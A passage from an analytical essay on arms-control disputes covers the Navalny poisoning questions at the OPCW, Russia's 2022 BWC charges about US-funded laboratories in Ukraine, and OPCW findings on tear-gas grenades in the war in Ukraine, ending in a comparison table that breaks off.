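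The complaint about the OPCW's visit to Berlin also has some merit. The CWC allows a member to invite the OPCW without telling anyone else, and Russia did not dispute this. But Russia says senior OPCW officials repeatedly denied receiving a German request until 14 September, eight days after their team had watched the sampling. If that is true, they should have declined to comment, because a false denial gave Russia a reason to distrust them.

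Russia also asked for video of the sampling, which it says OPCW rules require, and complained in November 2021 that its July request had gone unanswered. The request was reasonable, and the OPCW could at least have said whether any footage existed.

Other complaints were weaker. Russia stressed the conflicting dates given for Germany's request, 20 August and 4 September, because Navalny was still in Russia on 20 August. In August 2021 the OPCW (2021) published Germany's original letter, dated 4 September. The poisoning happened on 20 August, so somebody had probably confused the two dates. Russia still raised the discrepancy again in November.

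Russia also had access to the patient, since its doctors in Omsk had treated Navalny for two days and could take whatever samples they needed, as Britain pointed out. Russia maintained that these doctors had found no poison. An independent test of their samples could have supported that, but Russia wanted its own specialists to take part in any examination, at a laboratory in Saint Petersburg.

Russia had a better case for examining a water bottle on which German chemists had found traces of the same poison. Navalny's colleagues had carried it to Berlin, so it had no proper chain of custody, and Germany would not hand it over. But the finding of poisoning rested on blood that the OPCW team had watched hospital staff draw, not on the bottle.

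### Why the questions never ran out

In the first rounds of questions under Article IX, the government that asks a question also judges the answer. On 15 November 2021, Russia's delegation to the OPCW rejected every reply Russia had received and promised to "continue to press" for more (*Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Ninth Session*, 2021).

Some of the questions already had answers. Russia wanted to know who had accompanied Navalny on the flight to Berlin and which government department they belonged to. Germany replied that no German official had been on board, yet Russia kept the question on its list. In other questions, Russia assumed what it needed to prove. It said the main question was how the poison had got into Navalny's samples "outside the territory of the Russian Federation", which nobody who believed that the poisoning had happened in Russia could answer.

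Russia then used the missing answers as a reason to do nothing. It said its police needed the foreign evidence to decide whether there were grounds for a criminal case. France replied that Russia should first open its own credible inquiry. Russia's delegation to the OPCW (2021) said it would resume cooperation only after Germany, France and Sweden had met what it considered their obligations.

An innocent government might have asked many of the same questions, especially about the formula, but Russia did little to get them answered, and that counts against it. Neither side moved on to Article IX's later steps, the expert group and the special session of the Executive Council, though either could have. An opinion article in The Hill argued that the exchange had "backfired" by giving Russian diplomats a chance to sow doubt and delay action. That seems right, but the 45 states also stopped when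 the treaty still gave them stronger options than sending another letter.

### The frog toxin and a third round of questions

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. The UK Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026) reports that tests on samples from him found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs.

Meduza's *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations* (2026) reports that Russia's OPCW envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, first argued that the toxin fell under the BWC and was outside the OPCW's authority. The argument was weak, because toxins fall under both treaties. In March he suggested that somebody in the West might have added epibatidine to the samples, according to TASS's *Russia's permanent OPCW rep suggests West falsified Navalny results*. He offered no evidence, but the suggestion is harder to rule out than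 it would have been in 2020, because the five governments' announcement did not explain who had taken the samples, how they had left Russia or who had held them since. FDD (2026), a hawkish American think tank, urged the five governments to invite the OPCW to verify their results.

On 5 March the five governments sent Russia four questions under Article IX, this time through the Executive Council. Two of the questions were how long Russia had been running an epibatidine weapons programme and why it had not declared it (France's delegation to the OPCW, *Déclaration de la France prononcée par la délégation française*, 2026). Russia could not answer either as written without admitting that it had such a programme. The programme's existence was also an inference, since one killing needs only a small amount of poison. A German diplomat nevertheless treated it as established and warned the Council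 against entering Russia's "maze of smoke and mirrors" (Korczynski, *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, 2026).

Russia replied on 13 March, and France sent a follow-up letter on 4 May. In July Tarabrin denied that Russia was refusing to cooperate and said it had provided all its clarifications on time, according to RIA Novosti's *Постпред при ОЗХО опроверг утверждения о неготовности России сотрудничать* (2026). Russia had answered the March request within eight days, so he was right about the timing of at least that reply.

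## Russia's 2022 charges about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine

After defending itself against accusations over Salisbury and Navalny, Russia made an accusation of its own under the BWC in 2022. It alleged that the United States was paying for military germ research in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia called the second formal consultative meeting in the treaty's history and then made the first complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. Hardly any government endorsed the charge, but no independent body investigated it, and Russia still says it is waiting for answers.

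Russian officials and pro-Russian websites had told similar stories for over a decade, first about an American-funded laboratory near Tbilisi, Georgia, and from 2013 about Ukraine. The campaign escalated after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 6 March Russia claimed on Twitter that Ukraine was hastily removing the traces of a military biological programme financed by the Pentagon. Ukrainian scientists were destroying germs, but on the advice of the World Health Organization, in case an attack or untrained soldiers released them. Russia then published what it said were secret documents from captured laboratories, but Zanders points out that many of them had been on public websites for years. By the end of May Russia had raised the matter at three Security Council meetings, and UN disarmament officials had replied that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

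### Four charges and the replies

The United States did fund laboratories in Ukraine, and the dispute was about what the money paid for. In 1991 the American government began its Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which secured weapons left over from the Soviet Union and found civilian work for the scientists who had built them. In 2005 the Pentagon and Ukraine's health ministry agreed to work together to keep dangerous germs and expertise from spreading.

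*Biological weapon allegations*, Lentzos's chapter in the SIPRI Yearbook 2023, lists the four points Russia concentrated on: an American patent with possible uses in biological warfare, the germ collections in Ukrainian laboratories, a drone with a sprayer, and the Pentagon's funding. The United States and Ukraine rejected all four.

Russia's questions about patents eventually covered three American ones, for technology related to turning toxins into weapons. *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges* (Quinn, 2022) reports the American delegation's reply that a patent does not authorise anyone to make an invention, and only gives its owner a legal means of stopping others from using it. The delegation added that Russia had issued similar patents, and suggested that members discuss how to handle such applications. The reply deals with the legal question, but to show a violation, Russia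 would have needed evidence that somebody had built a patented device, which a patent can't supply.

Russia argued that the strains in the laboratories' collections had little to do with the diseases common in Ukraine. American and Ukrainian experts described their cooperation as help with public health, laboratory safety and disease surveillance. Laboratories also need samples of rare diseases to recognise them, so keeping strains that are uncommon locally proves little.

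The drone was a Turkish-made Bayraktar with equipment that Russia said could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol. Like the crop duster in the Cuban case, the equipment was at most evidence that somebody could have released something. To support its charge, Russia needed to connect the equipment to a germ, a test or an order.

Russia's most detailed charge concerned funding. The Russian Federation's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022), a working paper for the meeting, cites a clause in the 2005 agreement under which Ukraine would send dangerous strains to American laboratories on request. Russia argued that the clause would create "legal prerequisites" for a violation if the United States chose strains for their virulence or resistance to antibiotics. The paper contains no example of such a request. The projects it names studied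 infections such as tick-borne encephalitis and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever inside Ukraine, as a public health programme would also do.

Russia also cited a 2018 plan for a Pentagon agency to fund 30 Ukrainian defence ministry facilities, and a 2015 memo in which the Kherson branch of Ukraine's security service worried that an American contractor was gaining control over Ukrainian laboratories. If the memo is genuine, it shows that some Ukrainian officials distrusted the programme. But the branch also listed the danger that somebody might use the programme's data for "accusing our country of involvement in the development of biological weapons", as Russia was now doing.

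The American delegation answered that Article X of the BWC encourages members to help each other with peaceful biology. It added that Russia had been a founding partner in the threat reduction work and had benefited from similar projects until it ended the cooperation in 2014. Russia had also accused the United States and Ukraine of trying to turn migratory birds into weapons. The Americans said the bird projects tracked bird flu as part of an international effort that the World Health Organization encouraged.

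Russia's best point was about secrecy. Under the 2005 agreement, the Pentagon could restrict access to results, which Ukraine then had to withdraw from public sources. Giving a foreign defence ministry that power over research on dangerous germs will attract suspicion even if the work is harmless. An independent visitor with access to the restricted results could have eased the suspicion better than another assurance, but the BWC has no inspectors.

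Georgia had tried something similar on its own initiative. In 2018 it and Germany reported to BWC members on a peer-review visit to the laboratory near Tbilisi, but Russia kept up its accusations. Such a visit may never satisfy a determined accuser, but it gives other governments evidence beyond the two sides' claims. Ukraine would have found a visit much harder to arrange during a war.

### From a ten-day demand to a closed meeting

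Zanders found no sign that Russia tried to consult Ukraine or the United States before June 2022. On 13 June Russia sent Washington a note with documents attached and asked for a reply within ten days, which is the deadline under the CWC but not the BWC. The United States replied on the tenth day that the attachments were "unreadable or virtually unreadable", asked for legible copies and promised to answer within 30 days of receiving them. Russia refused, and on 29 June it requested a formal consultative meeting.

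Russia could have sent more readable copies if it wanted an answer, but the American reply was a little convenient too. According to Lentzos, Washington also complained that Russia had mischaracterised publicly available documents. If the documents were public, American officials could probably have found readable versions.

Delegates settled the arrangements at an informal meeting on 27 July. The formal meeting opened with a short procedural session on 26 August, 58 days after the request, which kept it within the 60-day limit. Delegates returned to Geneva for the substantive discussion from 5 to 9 September. György Molnár of Hungary chaired the meeting, partly because Hungary had presided over the previous review conference. The vice-chairs came from Canada, China, Moldova and the United Kingdom.

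The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) lists 89 member states as participants, along with Syria, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. The sessions were closed, with no broadcast or summary records. But governments could publish their statements as working papers, and they published more than 70, so outsiders could follow the arguments much better than in 1997.

Russia presented its case on 5 September. Ukraine and the United States answered that day and the next, and on 7 September 42 members gave their views. Zanders writes that the two accused governments addressed the concerns Russia had notified them of, while the Russian delegation kept raising new ones. A senior diplomat told him that Russia also repeatedly interrupted other speakers, especially when they mentioned the war.

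The new questions did more damage than the interruptions. No rule required Russia to settle its list of questions in advance, so Ukraine and the United States could never finish answering it. However thorough their earlier replies were, Russia could truthfully say at the close that some questions were still unanswered.

Russia had apparently chosen its conclusion before it heard the American and Ukrainian answers. On 5 September other delegates discovered that it was already collecting signatures for a joint statement deploring the meeting's outcome. Price (2022), in *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a State Department press statement, reports that Russia was doing this before the American and Ukrainian presentations began. Zanders's account and this one both come from the same side, since Zanders has advised the Belgian and EU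 delegations at BWC meetings. Diplomats often draft closing statements early, but a government that wanted to hear the answers would have waited for them before asking others to declare them inadequate. Belarus read out the statement on the last day on behalf of eight countries, including Russia, China and Cuba.

### No consensus, and two accounts of what that meant

Delegates adopted the meeting's report by consensus. In it they recorded that "No consensus was reached regarding the outcome of the Formal Consultative Meeting". They also welcomed both sides' efforts to clarify their positions, and noted that the consultation had followed the procedure agreed in 1991.

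Konstantin Vorontsov, who led the Russian delegation, said that "the overwhelming majority of the claims put forward by Russia have gone unanswered". He concluded that members should continue the consultations and use every other instrument in the treaty, including Article VI. In Washington, Price said that the American delegation had "effectively exposed Russia's disinformation tactics" and dispelled the allegations, but he did not mention that the meeting had failed to agree on a conclusion.

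The US version was closer to what most speakers had said, but the meeting had not cleared anyone. No vote was held, and one would probably not have changed that. By Lentzos's count, 42 governments besides the two accused rejected the charges. Under the review conference rules that members had adopted, a motion declaring the charges unfounded needed a majority of the 89 states taking part, or 45 votes. If all 44 governments had voted for it, it would have fallen one short. Any of the many states that took no side could have supplied the missing vote.

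### The first complaint under Article VI

On 24 October 2022 Russia lodged its complaint with the Security Council. It attached a 310-page dossier of the same material it had shown BWC members a few weeks earlier. Six of the Council's fifteen members had already rejected that material in Geneva.

Russia also submitted a draft resolution to set up a commission of inquiry made up of all fifteen Council members. Russia and the United States would therefore have judged their own dispute, while Ukraine, which Russia had also accused, would have had no seat. The draft did not specify who would lead the inquiry or how it would check the evidence. The commission was to report by 30 November, in time for the BWC review conference. That deadline was 28 days after the Council's vote, which Mexico's delegate called "not realistic".

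The main obstacle was verifying Russia's evidence, and more time would not have made that possible. Russia said it had found the documents in laboratories its troops had captured, and UN investigators could not lawfully enter that territory without Ukraine's consent. After months of occupation, no one could have established a chain of custody that ruled out tampering. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, once spoke of "dispatching" the commission, the only hint that anyone would have visited a laboratory.

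UN officials repeated on 27 October that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Nebenzia dismissed this because their office relied on Ukraine's own declarations and could not check them. The officials agreed that they had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate, so their statement was weak evidence that Ukraine was innocent, although Zanders believes that it strongly influenced other Council members. But Russia still had to support its accusation, and the officials' inability to investigate was not evidence for it.

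### Why ten members abstained

On 2 November Russia and China voted for the draft, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. All ten elected members abstained: Albania, Brazil, Gabon, Ghana, India, Ireland, Kenya, Mexico, Norway and the United Arab Emirates. The draft got two of the nine votes it needed.

The abstentions surprised observers because the ten elected members disagreed about the charge. Albania's delegate had said that the Council could have called its October meeting a "briefing on nothing", while Gabon wanted the Council to take the allegations seriously and investigate. According to Zanders, the elected members arranged the joint abstention to avoid showing their divisions. Together they could also ensure that the draft failed, however the five permanent members voted.

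The Council members who wanted Russia's resolution to fail had several reasons. BWC members had never agreed on how an investigation under Article VI should work. Some Council members were willing to consider an inquiry but feared that Russia's hurried version would become the model for later ones. They asked for a precise mandate and structure, but Russia reportedly ignored the request. Russia had also written the resolution on how to deal with its own complaint, which a BWC member without a seat on the Council could not have done. Norway called it "deeply problematic" that the state making the complaint had written the resolution.

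Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022) reports that several elected members also objected to the evidence, because Russia had brought back documents that had already failed to convince another body. Some developing countries worried that donors might become more reluctant to help with disease control elsewhere if an American-funded laboratory could face a vague investigation because a defence ministry had paid for it.

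Abstaining kept the ten members united, but it made the result harder to interpret. Anyone who saw only the vote count might think the Council had split almost evenly. Lentzos concludes from the published explanations and summaries that thirteen members thought the allegations lacked evidence. That conclusion may be too strong, because she had formal explanations from only eight members, and Gabon had called for an investigation days earlier.

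China justified its vote by saying that the Geneva meeting had not fully answered Russia's questions and that a fair investigation could address them. It did not endorse the charge. The three Western permanent members mostly attacked Russia's motives and argued that Moscow would reject any finding it disliked. They were probably right about Moscow, but an investigation would also have informed governments that had not made up their minds, and the three said little about what kind of inquiry they would have accepted.

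### Did three members cast a veto?

The vote did not settle whether the three Western permanent members could have vetoed the commission if it had won enough support. They could not have vetoed it if setting it up was a procedural matter.

Zanders argues that the vote was procedural because Russia asked the Council to create a commission and choose its members, not to decide whether the United States and Ukraine had broken the treaty. He also cites the Council president's announcement that the draft had "failed to obtain the required number of votes". After a veto, the president would have referred to the negative vote of a permanent member.

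His point about the content of the draft is reasonable. The president's words are weaker evidence, because a draft with two votes in favour lacks the required number under either rule. Diplomats from several elected members told Zanders that they also considered the vote procedural, but at least one permanent member's lawyers thought it was substantive.

If the Security Council can set up a BWC investigation by a procedural vote, a permanent member could not veto a later inquiry into its own laboratories. Russia would then have helped to establish a procedure that other governments could use to investigate it.

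### A review conference without a declaration

BWC members met for their ninth review conference on 28 November 2022, less than four weeks after the vote. They normally adopt a final declaration at these conferences that reviews the treaty article by article. An accurate review of Articles V and VI now had to mention Russia's two attempts to use them.

*BWC Review Conference Dispatch* (Mackby and Katakam, 2023) describes how the talks broke down. Russia wanted the declaration to stress the need for further investigation and to call the American and Ukrainian answers insufficient. Zanders adds that Russia blocked any mention of how the consultative meeting and the Security Council vote had ended. The day before the conference closed, delegates still had a 14-page draft declaration. After consultations that lasted until the early morning of 16 December, the conference president, Leonardo Bencini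 of Italy, announced that delegates could not agree on it.

Russia's charges were only one of several disputes behind the failure. One of Russia's proposals was useful, which was to have government experts write guidelines for investigations under Article VI. The elected Council members had listed the lack of such guidelines among their objections to the commission. But Russia had asked for the investigation before proposing rules for it, and by December few governments trusted its reasons.

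The conference did set up the working group on strengthening the treaty. In the closing session Vorontsov blamed an unnamed country for blocking the declaration and said that Russia would not accept foreign military agencies handling germs near its border. Kenneth Ward, who led the American delegation, replied that the only threat to the Russian people was their own government, then walked out with his colleagues.

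### Questions that stay open

Russia raised the matter again in the working group in August 2023, arguing that its questions were still pending because the 2022 meeting had reached no consensus. When the chair answered that the subject was not on the agenda, Russia submitted the questions as a working paper. The next day it added that a member may call consultative meetings as often as it likes, and that Russia might call another if it obtained new evidence.

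In June 2026 the office of the US Director of National Intelligence released documents that it said showed "longstanding" American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. On 19 June the Russian news site Lenta.ru reported that Alexei Rtishchev, the general who commands Russia's chemical and biological defence troops, called the documents proof that Ukraine had violated the BWC.

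Proof of funding does little to support Russia's charge. The United States had never denied paying for laboratories in Ukraine, and had described the work in its reports to BWC members. To prove a violation, the documents would have to show a hostile purpose, or quantities of biological agents or toxins that no peaceful purpose could explain. The release was still politically valuable to Moscow, because an American agency had presented the funding as a revelation.

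According to the state broadcaster RT, Vorontsov told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee on 20 October 2026 that Russia was still waiting for American answers. Russia had sent its first note more than four years earlier.

### The talks on strengthening the treaty

The working group has spent those four years on the weaknesses the dispute exposed and many others. Its mandate covers verification, the yearly declarations, scientific advice, and help for poorer members. It must send its recommendations to the next review conference, in 2027.

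Delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report by the end of the working group's August 2026 session, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, a British specialist. That figure overstates the progress, because every paragraph remains provisional until members adopt the whole report. On the opening day, some delegations refused to confirm wording they had accepted in informal talks. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, sent everyone home early to "think about if they want to be serious".

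Russia and Iran had raised objections in the preceding sessions, and a week before the August session their ministers promised to cooperate more closely on the BWC. Russia also pressed the group to consider its proposal on declaring military laboratories overseas, which grew out of the same complaint as its charges against Ukraine. Such declarations could be useful even if the charges were false. The United States also created difficulties by questioning wording on legally binding verification and opposing contributions to an assistance fund from non-member donors such as the EU.

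Even if the negotiations succeeded completely, the BWC would still have no inspectors. The draft provides for another working group on verification, open to all members. In August, delegates were still arguing over what the group could discuss and whether its results could be legally binding. They had also put off deciding how far the new bodies would need consensus. Without a decision, a state in a dispute might be able to block their work as easily as it can block a consultative meeting.

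Bencini warned the August session that if members failed to agree, "the whole process risks imploding". The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with a video address by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who called for stronger controls on biological weapons (Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026)). Delegates had until 11 December to finish the report and adopt it by consensus.

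## Tear gas and chloropicrin in the war in Ukraine: accusations from both sides, 2022 to 2026

Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of using chemical weapons during the war in Ukraine. Unlike the BWC members who argued over Ukraine's laboratories, CWC members could turn to inspectors. In three reports, the OPCW confirmed that grenades found at Ukrainian positions had contained tear gas. It did not say who had dropped them, because its teams had no mandate to find out.

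### Why police may use a gas that armies may not

The gas is CS, a common tear gas. The CWC classes it as a riot control agent, a chemical that quickly irritates or disables people and whose effects wear off soon after exposure ends. Police may use such agents, but Article I forbids members to use them "as a method of warfare".

The rule forbids soldiers to use tear gas even against people they may lawfully shoot. One reason is that troops who smell gas cannot tell at once whether it is tear gas or something lethal, and may retaliate with something worse. Another is that tear gas makes ordinary weapons deadlier.

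The *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine*, from Ukraine's Permanent Representation to the OPCW, says that a Russian special forces unit posted a video on Telegram in January 2025 showing a drone dropping what looks like a gas grenade on a Ukrainian shelter. Smoke pours out, the soldiers leave for another dugout, and a second drone attacks with explosives. Tear gas is more dangerous to soldiers in a dugout than to demonstrators, who can walk away into clean air. Soldiers who leave may come under fire, and those who stay breathe a much higher dose. Ukraine says that some of its soldiers have died from the gas in such shelters.

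### Nineteen samples and seven grenades

In May 2024 the OPCW called the information from both sides "insufficiently substantiated" and noted that neither had asked for an investigation, as The Kyiv Independent reported. Ukraine then invited technical assistance visits. *OPCW Visits Ukraine on Chemical Weapons Allegations* (Rozei, 2024) describes the first, on 2 and 3 July. Under the same agreement, the OPCW supplied 70 gas detectors and trained 20 Ukrainian emergency workers to use them. Later visits led to the three reports.

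| Report | Incidents | What Ukraine handed over | Where laboratories found CS or its chemical relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Illinka, 20 September 2024 | 1 grenade, 2 soil samples | The grenade and the soil beside it; a trace in soil 10 metres away (one laboratory only) |
| February 2025 | Mariivka, 2 October 2024; Illinka, 12 and 14 October | 4 grenades, 3 soil and 2 plant samples | All four grenades and the soil or plants beside them; nothing in the two control samples |
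| June 2025 | Mariivka, 28 February 2025 | 2 grenades, 2 soil and 2 plant samples, a burnt drone | Both grenades and the soil and plants beside them; traces on the drone and in soil 15 metres away (one laboratory only) |

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, collected every sample one to seven days after the incident. The OPCW's experts took no samples of their own from the trenches, so they had to check whether they could trust the SBU's.

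The OPCW (2024) describes how they did this for the September grenade. Border guards heard a drone and then something hitting the ground. One of them found a silver canister in the trench, smelled something pungent and left with streaming eyes. Two days later, SBU investigators filmed themselves collecting the canister.

The OPCW team checked that the seals on the packages were intact. It compared the SBU's paperwork with the time, place and device recorded in the photo and video files. It also filmed the messages on witnesses' phones that had passed the news up the chain of command, and checked their times. The team then interviewed four people, with only an interpreter also in the room. Two designated laboratories then separately analysed portions of each sample.

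The next report is more useful because the OPCW (2025) admitted what it could not confirm. It could not verify the date of a soldier's photograph of the Mariivka grenade. Some video files carried the wrong time, so the team checked them against footage from other cameras. Ukraine said the cameras' clocks had reset when the batteries were changed. Soldiers had also moved three grenades against instructions before the SBU arrived, to protect them from shelling. The team matched these grenades to earlier photographs whose dates it could verify. I would expect flaws like these in evidence from a trench under fire, and a record without any would have been more suspicious.

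The drone in the June 2025 report came closest to showing who was responsible. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), a Ukrainian soldier had intercepted the drone's video feed and recognised the power lines across the Dnieper, the river between his post and Russian-held territory. His commander shot at the drone when it was about 30 metres away, and it burned on the ground near two grenades.

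One of the two laboratories found a very low level of CS on the drone's frame. The report's conclusions mention this trace but do not repeat that only one laboratory found it. The trace is weak evidence, because a drone that burned beside two gas grenades could have picked up CS from the smoke. The team identified the drone's main parts but did not study the wreck further.

### What the custody checks could not exclude

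The reports do not identify who made the grenades, launched the drones or gave the orders. *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* (Rozei, 2025) quotes OPCW staff explaining that their mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from". They only had to determine whether the grenades had been found along the front.

In March 2025 Russia told the Executive Council that the February report contained "discrepancies". Russia also questioned the chain of custody, though the OPCW had already answered much of that objection in the report. A better objection is about what happened before the chain of custody began.

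Every check in the November 2024 report would have had the same result if a Ukrainian officer had obtained a Russian gas grenade and had a Ukrainian drone drop it near a border post whose guards knew nothing of the plan. The guards would have told the truth about what they heard and smelled, the SBU would have sealed a real grenade, the photographs would have had the right dates, and both laboratories would have found CS.

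That story is possible but unlikely. Ukraine says that Russian enterprises make this type of grenade, the RG-Vo, and that its own forces have none in service. A Russian unit published the January 2025 video itself. The University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents* reports that in May 2023 a Russian battalion commander, Vladislav Vodolazsky, claimed to have dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian soldiers. Anyone who claims that Ukraine staged everything has to explain why Russian soldiers took credit. Russian forces have very probably used tear gas as a weapon, though the OPCW has not said so in any report.

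The scale is much less certain. In July 2025 Ukraine reported 9,905 cases since February 2023 and said that 2,591 soldiers had sought medical care. In the same document, Ukrainian prosecutors said they had received information about more than 6,000 cases and verified 72. Many of the others may be real, since soldiers can rarely stop to collect evidence during an assault. But Ukraine also told the Executive Council that the OPCW's reports had "confirmed these concerns", although the OPCW had examined samples from five incidents. In November 2026 Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, called a later figure of more than 14,000 confirmed cases "mythical", RIA Novosti reported. He was exploiting a real weakness in Ukraine's case, which presented thousands of unchecked reports alongside a few well-documented ones.

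### Chloropicrin and evidence that stays secret

Chloropicrin is more dangerous than CS. It damages the lungs, and armies used it in the First World War. Farmers still fumigate soil with it, so possessing it proves little. But the CWC puts it on a control list and does not treat it as a riot control agent.

On 1 May 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using chloropicrin as well as tear gas against Ukrainian troops, according to Shephard Media's *US accuses Russia of using banned chemical weapons in Ukraine*. Six days later the OPCW said the information governments had given it was "insufficiently substantiated". The two statements are compatible, because Washington may have kept its best evidence to itself.

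Britain has made the same accusation, as The Moscow Times (2025) noted, and in October 2024 it imposed sanctions on the Russian army's chemical defence troops. In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services said they had gathered evidence that Russian drones were dropping chloropicrin to drive soldiers out of trenches. Agreement among four governments makes the accusation somewhat more credible, although allies share intelligence and may have relied partly on the same sources.

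The OPCW's laboratories had instructions to look for every chemical on the CWC's control lists, which include chloropicrin, and they reported none. This does not refute the charge, because all seven grenades were of a tear-gas type, and chloropicrin evaporates so easily that little might remain after several days in the open. The 72 cases that Ukrainian prosecutors had verified also involved only CS and CN, another tear gas. So the public case for chloropicrin still depends on trusting the intelligence services. According to the Russian state news site Vesti.ru, Tarabrin complained in July 2026 that Western governments relied on "classified data" without showing any proof. He has a point, and the four governments could partly address it by letting OPCW staff examine the data in confidence.

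Ukraine's papers show why a laboratory should check a first result before anyone announces it. In December 2024 Ukrainian specialists tested the remains of two homemade chemical devices with a portable analyser. For one device, the list of possible ingredients included the nerve agent cyclosarin (GF), a rat poison and several common solvents. The Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW did not base an accusation on this reading, and said that samples had gone to a specialised laboratory. A less careful government could have announced a nerve agent attack, as Haig announced mycotoxins in 1981 before other laboratories had repeated the result.

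### Russia's accusations and its own request for a visit

Russia says Ukraine is the one using chemical weapons. Sputnik's *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：禁化武组织专家或于2027年访问俄罗斯* (2026) reports that Moscow has sent the OPCW about 40 notes on the subject in three years. In July 2026 Russia alleged that Ukrainian forces had used chloropicrin munitions in the Donetsk region on 6 January and 17 April. It had earlier accused them of mining and blowing up tanks of ammonia and acids, according to Vesti.ru. Ukraine has called such charges "disinformation".

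These reports come from Russian state media, so they are evidence only of what Moscow alleges. The OPCW has not confirmed any of these allegations, but it also has not tested Russian samples the way it tested Ukraine's.

Russia asked for that in 2025 by requesting a technical assistance visit under the same provision that Ukraine had used. By September 2026 the visit had not taken place. Tarabrin told the news agency TASS that the OPCW was stalling because its experts would "inevitably" find proof against Ukraine, according to Vesti.ru. But in November he said he expected the visit in 2027, once the two sides had settled practical questions, including how to comply with the OPCW's internal procedures, according to Popov (2026) in *Тарабрин заявил, что Россия ожидает визит специалистов ОЗХО в 2027 году*.

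Russia says the chloropicrin attacks happened in the Donetsk region, which is Ukrainian territory under international law. If the experts go only to Russia, they will receive samples that Russian officials have already carried out of Ukraine, and the OPCW may find it difficult to decide whether to accept custody records that an occupying army started.

Even so, the delay is a mistake unless the OPCW has a reason it can defend in public. Ukraine had a published report less than two months after the Illinka incident, while Russia has waited since 2025 and can present the difference as bias. The OPCW could publish the conditions it has set and say which ones Russia has not met. That would expose Russia if it is bluffing and let other members object if the conditions are unreasonable.

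A visit would have the same limits for Russia as for Ukraine. Laboratories might find chloropicrin in a grenade that Russian soldiers say they took from a Ukrainian position. Russia would surely announce that the OPCW had confirmed a Ukrainian chemical attack, but the report would show only what the grenade contained and whether Russia's records of it were in order.

### Ukraine asks for a body that can name the culprit

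On 7 July 2025 Ukraine asked the OPCW's Director-General to take steps towards an independent mechanism that would investigate alleged chemical attacks in Ukraine, reassess the visit reports and identify "perpetrators, organisers, sponsors". Ukraine based its request on the June 2018 decision that also created the attribution team for Syria. In that decision, members said that those responsible for any chemical attack on a member's territory should be identified, but that team's mandate covers only Syria.

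The request had not led to an OPCW finding on responsibility by the time members met in The Hague from 23 to 27 November 2026. Russia had continued to oppose the idea, and in September a Russian diplomat said that Russia and China considered an OPCW attribution mechanism illegal, according to Sputnik.

Ukraine instead named a culprit itself. Shortly before the conference, the OPCW granted Ukraine's request to publish its national investigation of the September 2024 Illinka incident, according to Ukrinform's *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS*. The 2018 decision allows the Director-General to lend technical expertise to a member trying to identify who attacked it, and that may be as far as the OPCW can go without another vote.

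*Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) describes the 79-page report of that investigation. The OPCW said Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, which should not be read as agreement about the culprit. Thirty-five countries and the EU welcomed the report. Tarabrin replied that it rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. If the channel is gone, outsiders will find it hard to prove either side right unless somebody independent saved a copy.

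At the conference, Tarabrin's deputy said Moscow was still working with the OPCW to arrange its own visit. The same week, members again declined to elect Russia to the Executive Council.

### What a wider mandate could establish

Investigators with a mandate to name the culprit could start with evidence the OPCW already holds. It has kept the burnt drone, whose motors and electronics might carry serial numbers. Grenades described in the reports are marked 862-1-24 or 862-2-24, which look like batch codes. If 24 stands for 2024, which the OPCW has not established, the grenades cannot have come from the Soviet stocks that both countries inherited. The investigators could also compare impurities in the CS with those in CS known to come from particular factories.

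They could then test the staging story by finding out whether Ukrainian units had captured grenades from the same batches, where Ukrainian drones were flying at the time, and whether anyone had recorded the video feed that the soldier at Mariivka intercepted. Prisoners, deserters and intercepted radio traffic might show which Russian unit was opposite each post and whether its commander had ordered the use of gas. Ukraine says it has identified a Russian colonel who gave such an order in December 2023, and an outside team could check that claim.

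Russia would probably refuse to cooperate, as Syria did, but the team investigating Syria still reached conclusions from witnesses, flight records and laboratory work. Any new team should also have authority to examine Russia's charges against Ukraine. Otherwise, governments that have not taken sides would have reason to think it was working for Ukraine.

Chloropicrin use would be harder to prove than tear gas use. Somebody would have to collect soil or clothing soon after an attack and seal it in airtight containers, preferably with an independent observer present. A new team could train Ukrainian and Russian medics to do this, but it could not sample any gas that evaporated from the trenches in 2024.

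## Why both sides could claim to be vindicated

In every dispute described so far, the accused government denied the charge, and usually neither side conceded. The table compares the eight main charges, and its second column gives the most likely answer to each, based on the evidence available by December 2026.

| Charge | Was it true? | Inspectors' access | Evidence | Who decided | Outcome | What each side said |
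|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Yes | None until 1992 | Weak in 1980, strong by 1994 | Nobody | Yeltsin's admission, then a scientific study | US: a military accident. Soviet Union: bad meat |
| Yellow rain, 1981 | Probably not | None to the alleged attack sites | Weak | UN experts | Neither proven nor dismissed | US: toxins found. Soviet Union: a "malicious fabrication" |
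| Crop pest in Cuba, 1996 | Probably not | Nobody sent any | Circumstantial | BWC members, by consensus | No conclusion | Cuba: satisfied with the hearing. US: baseless |
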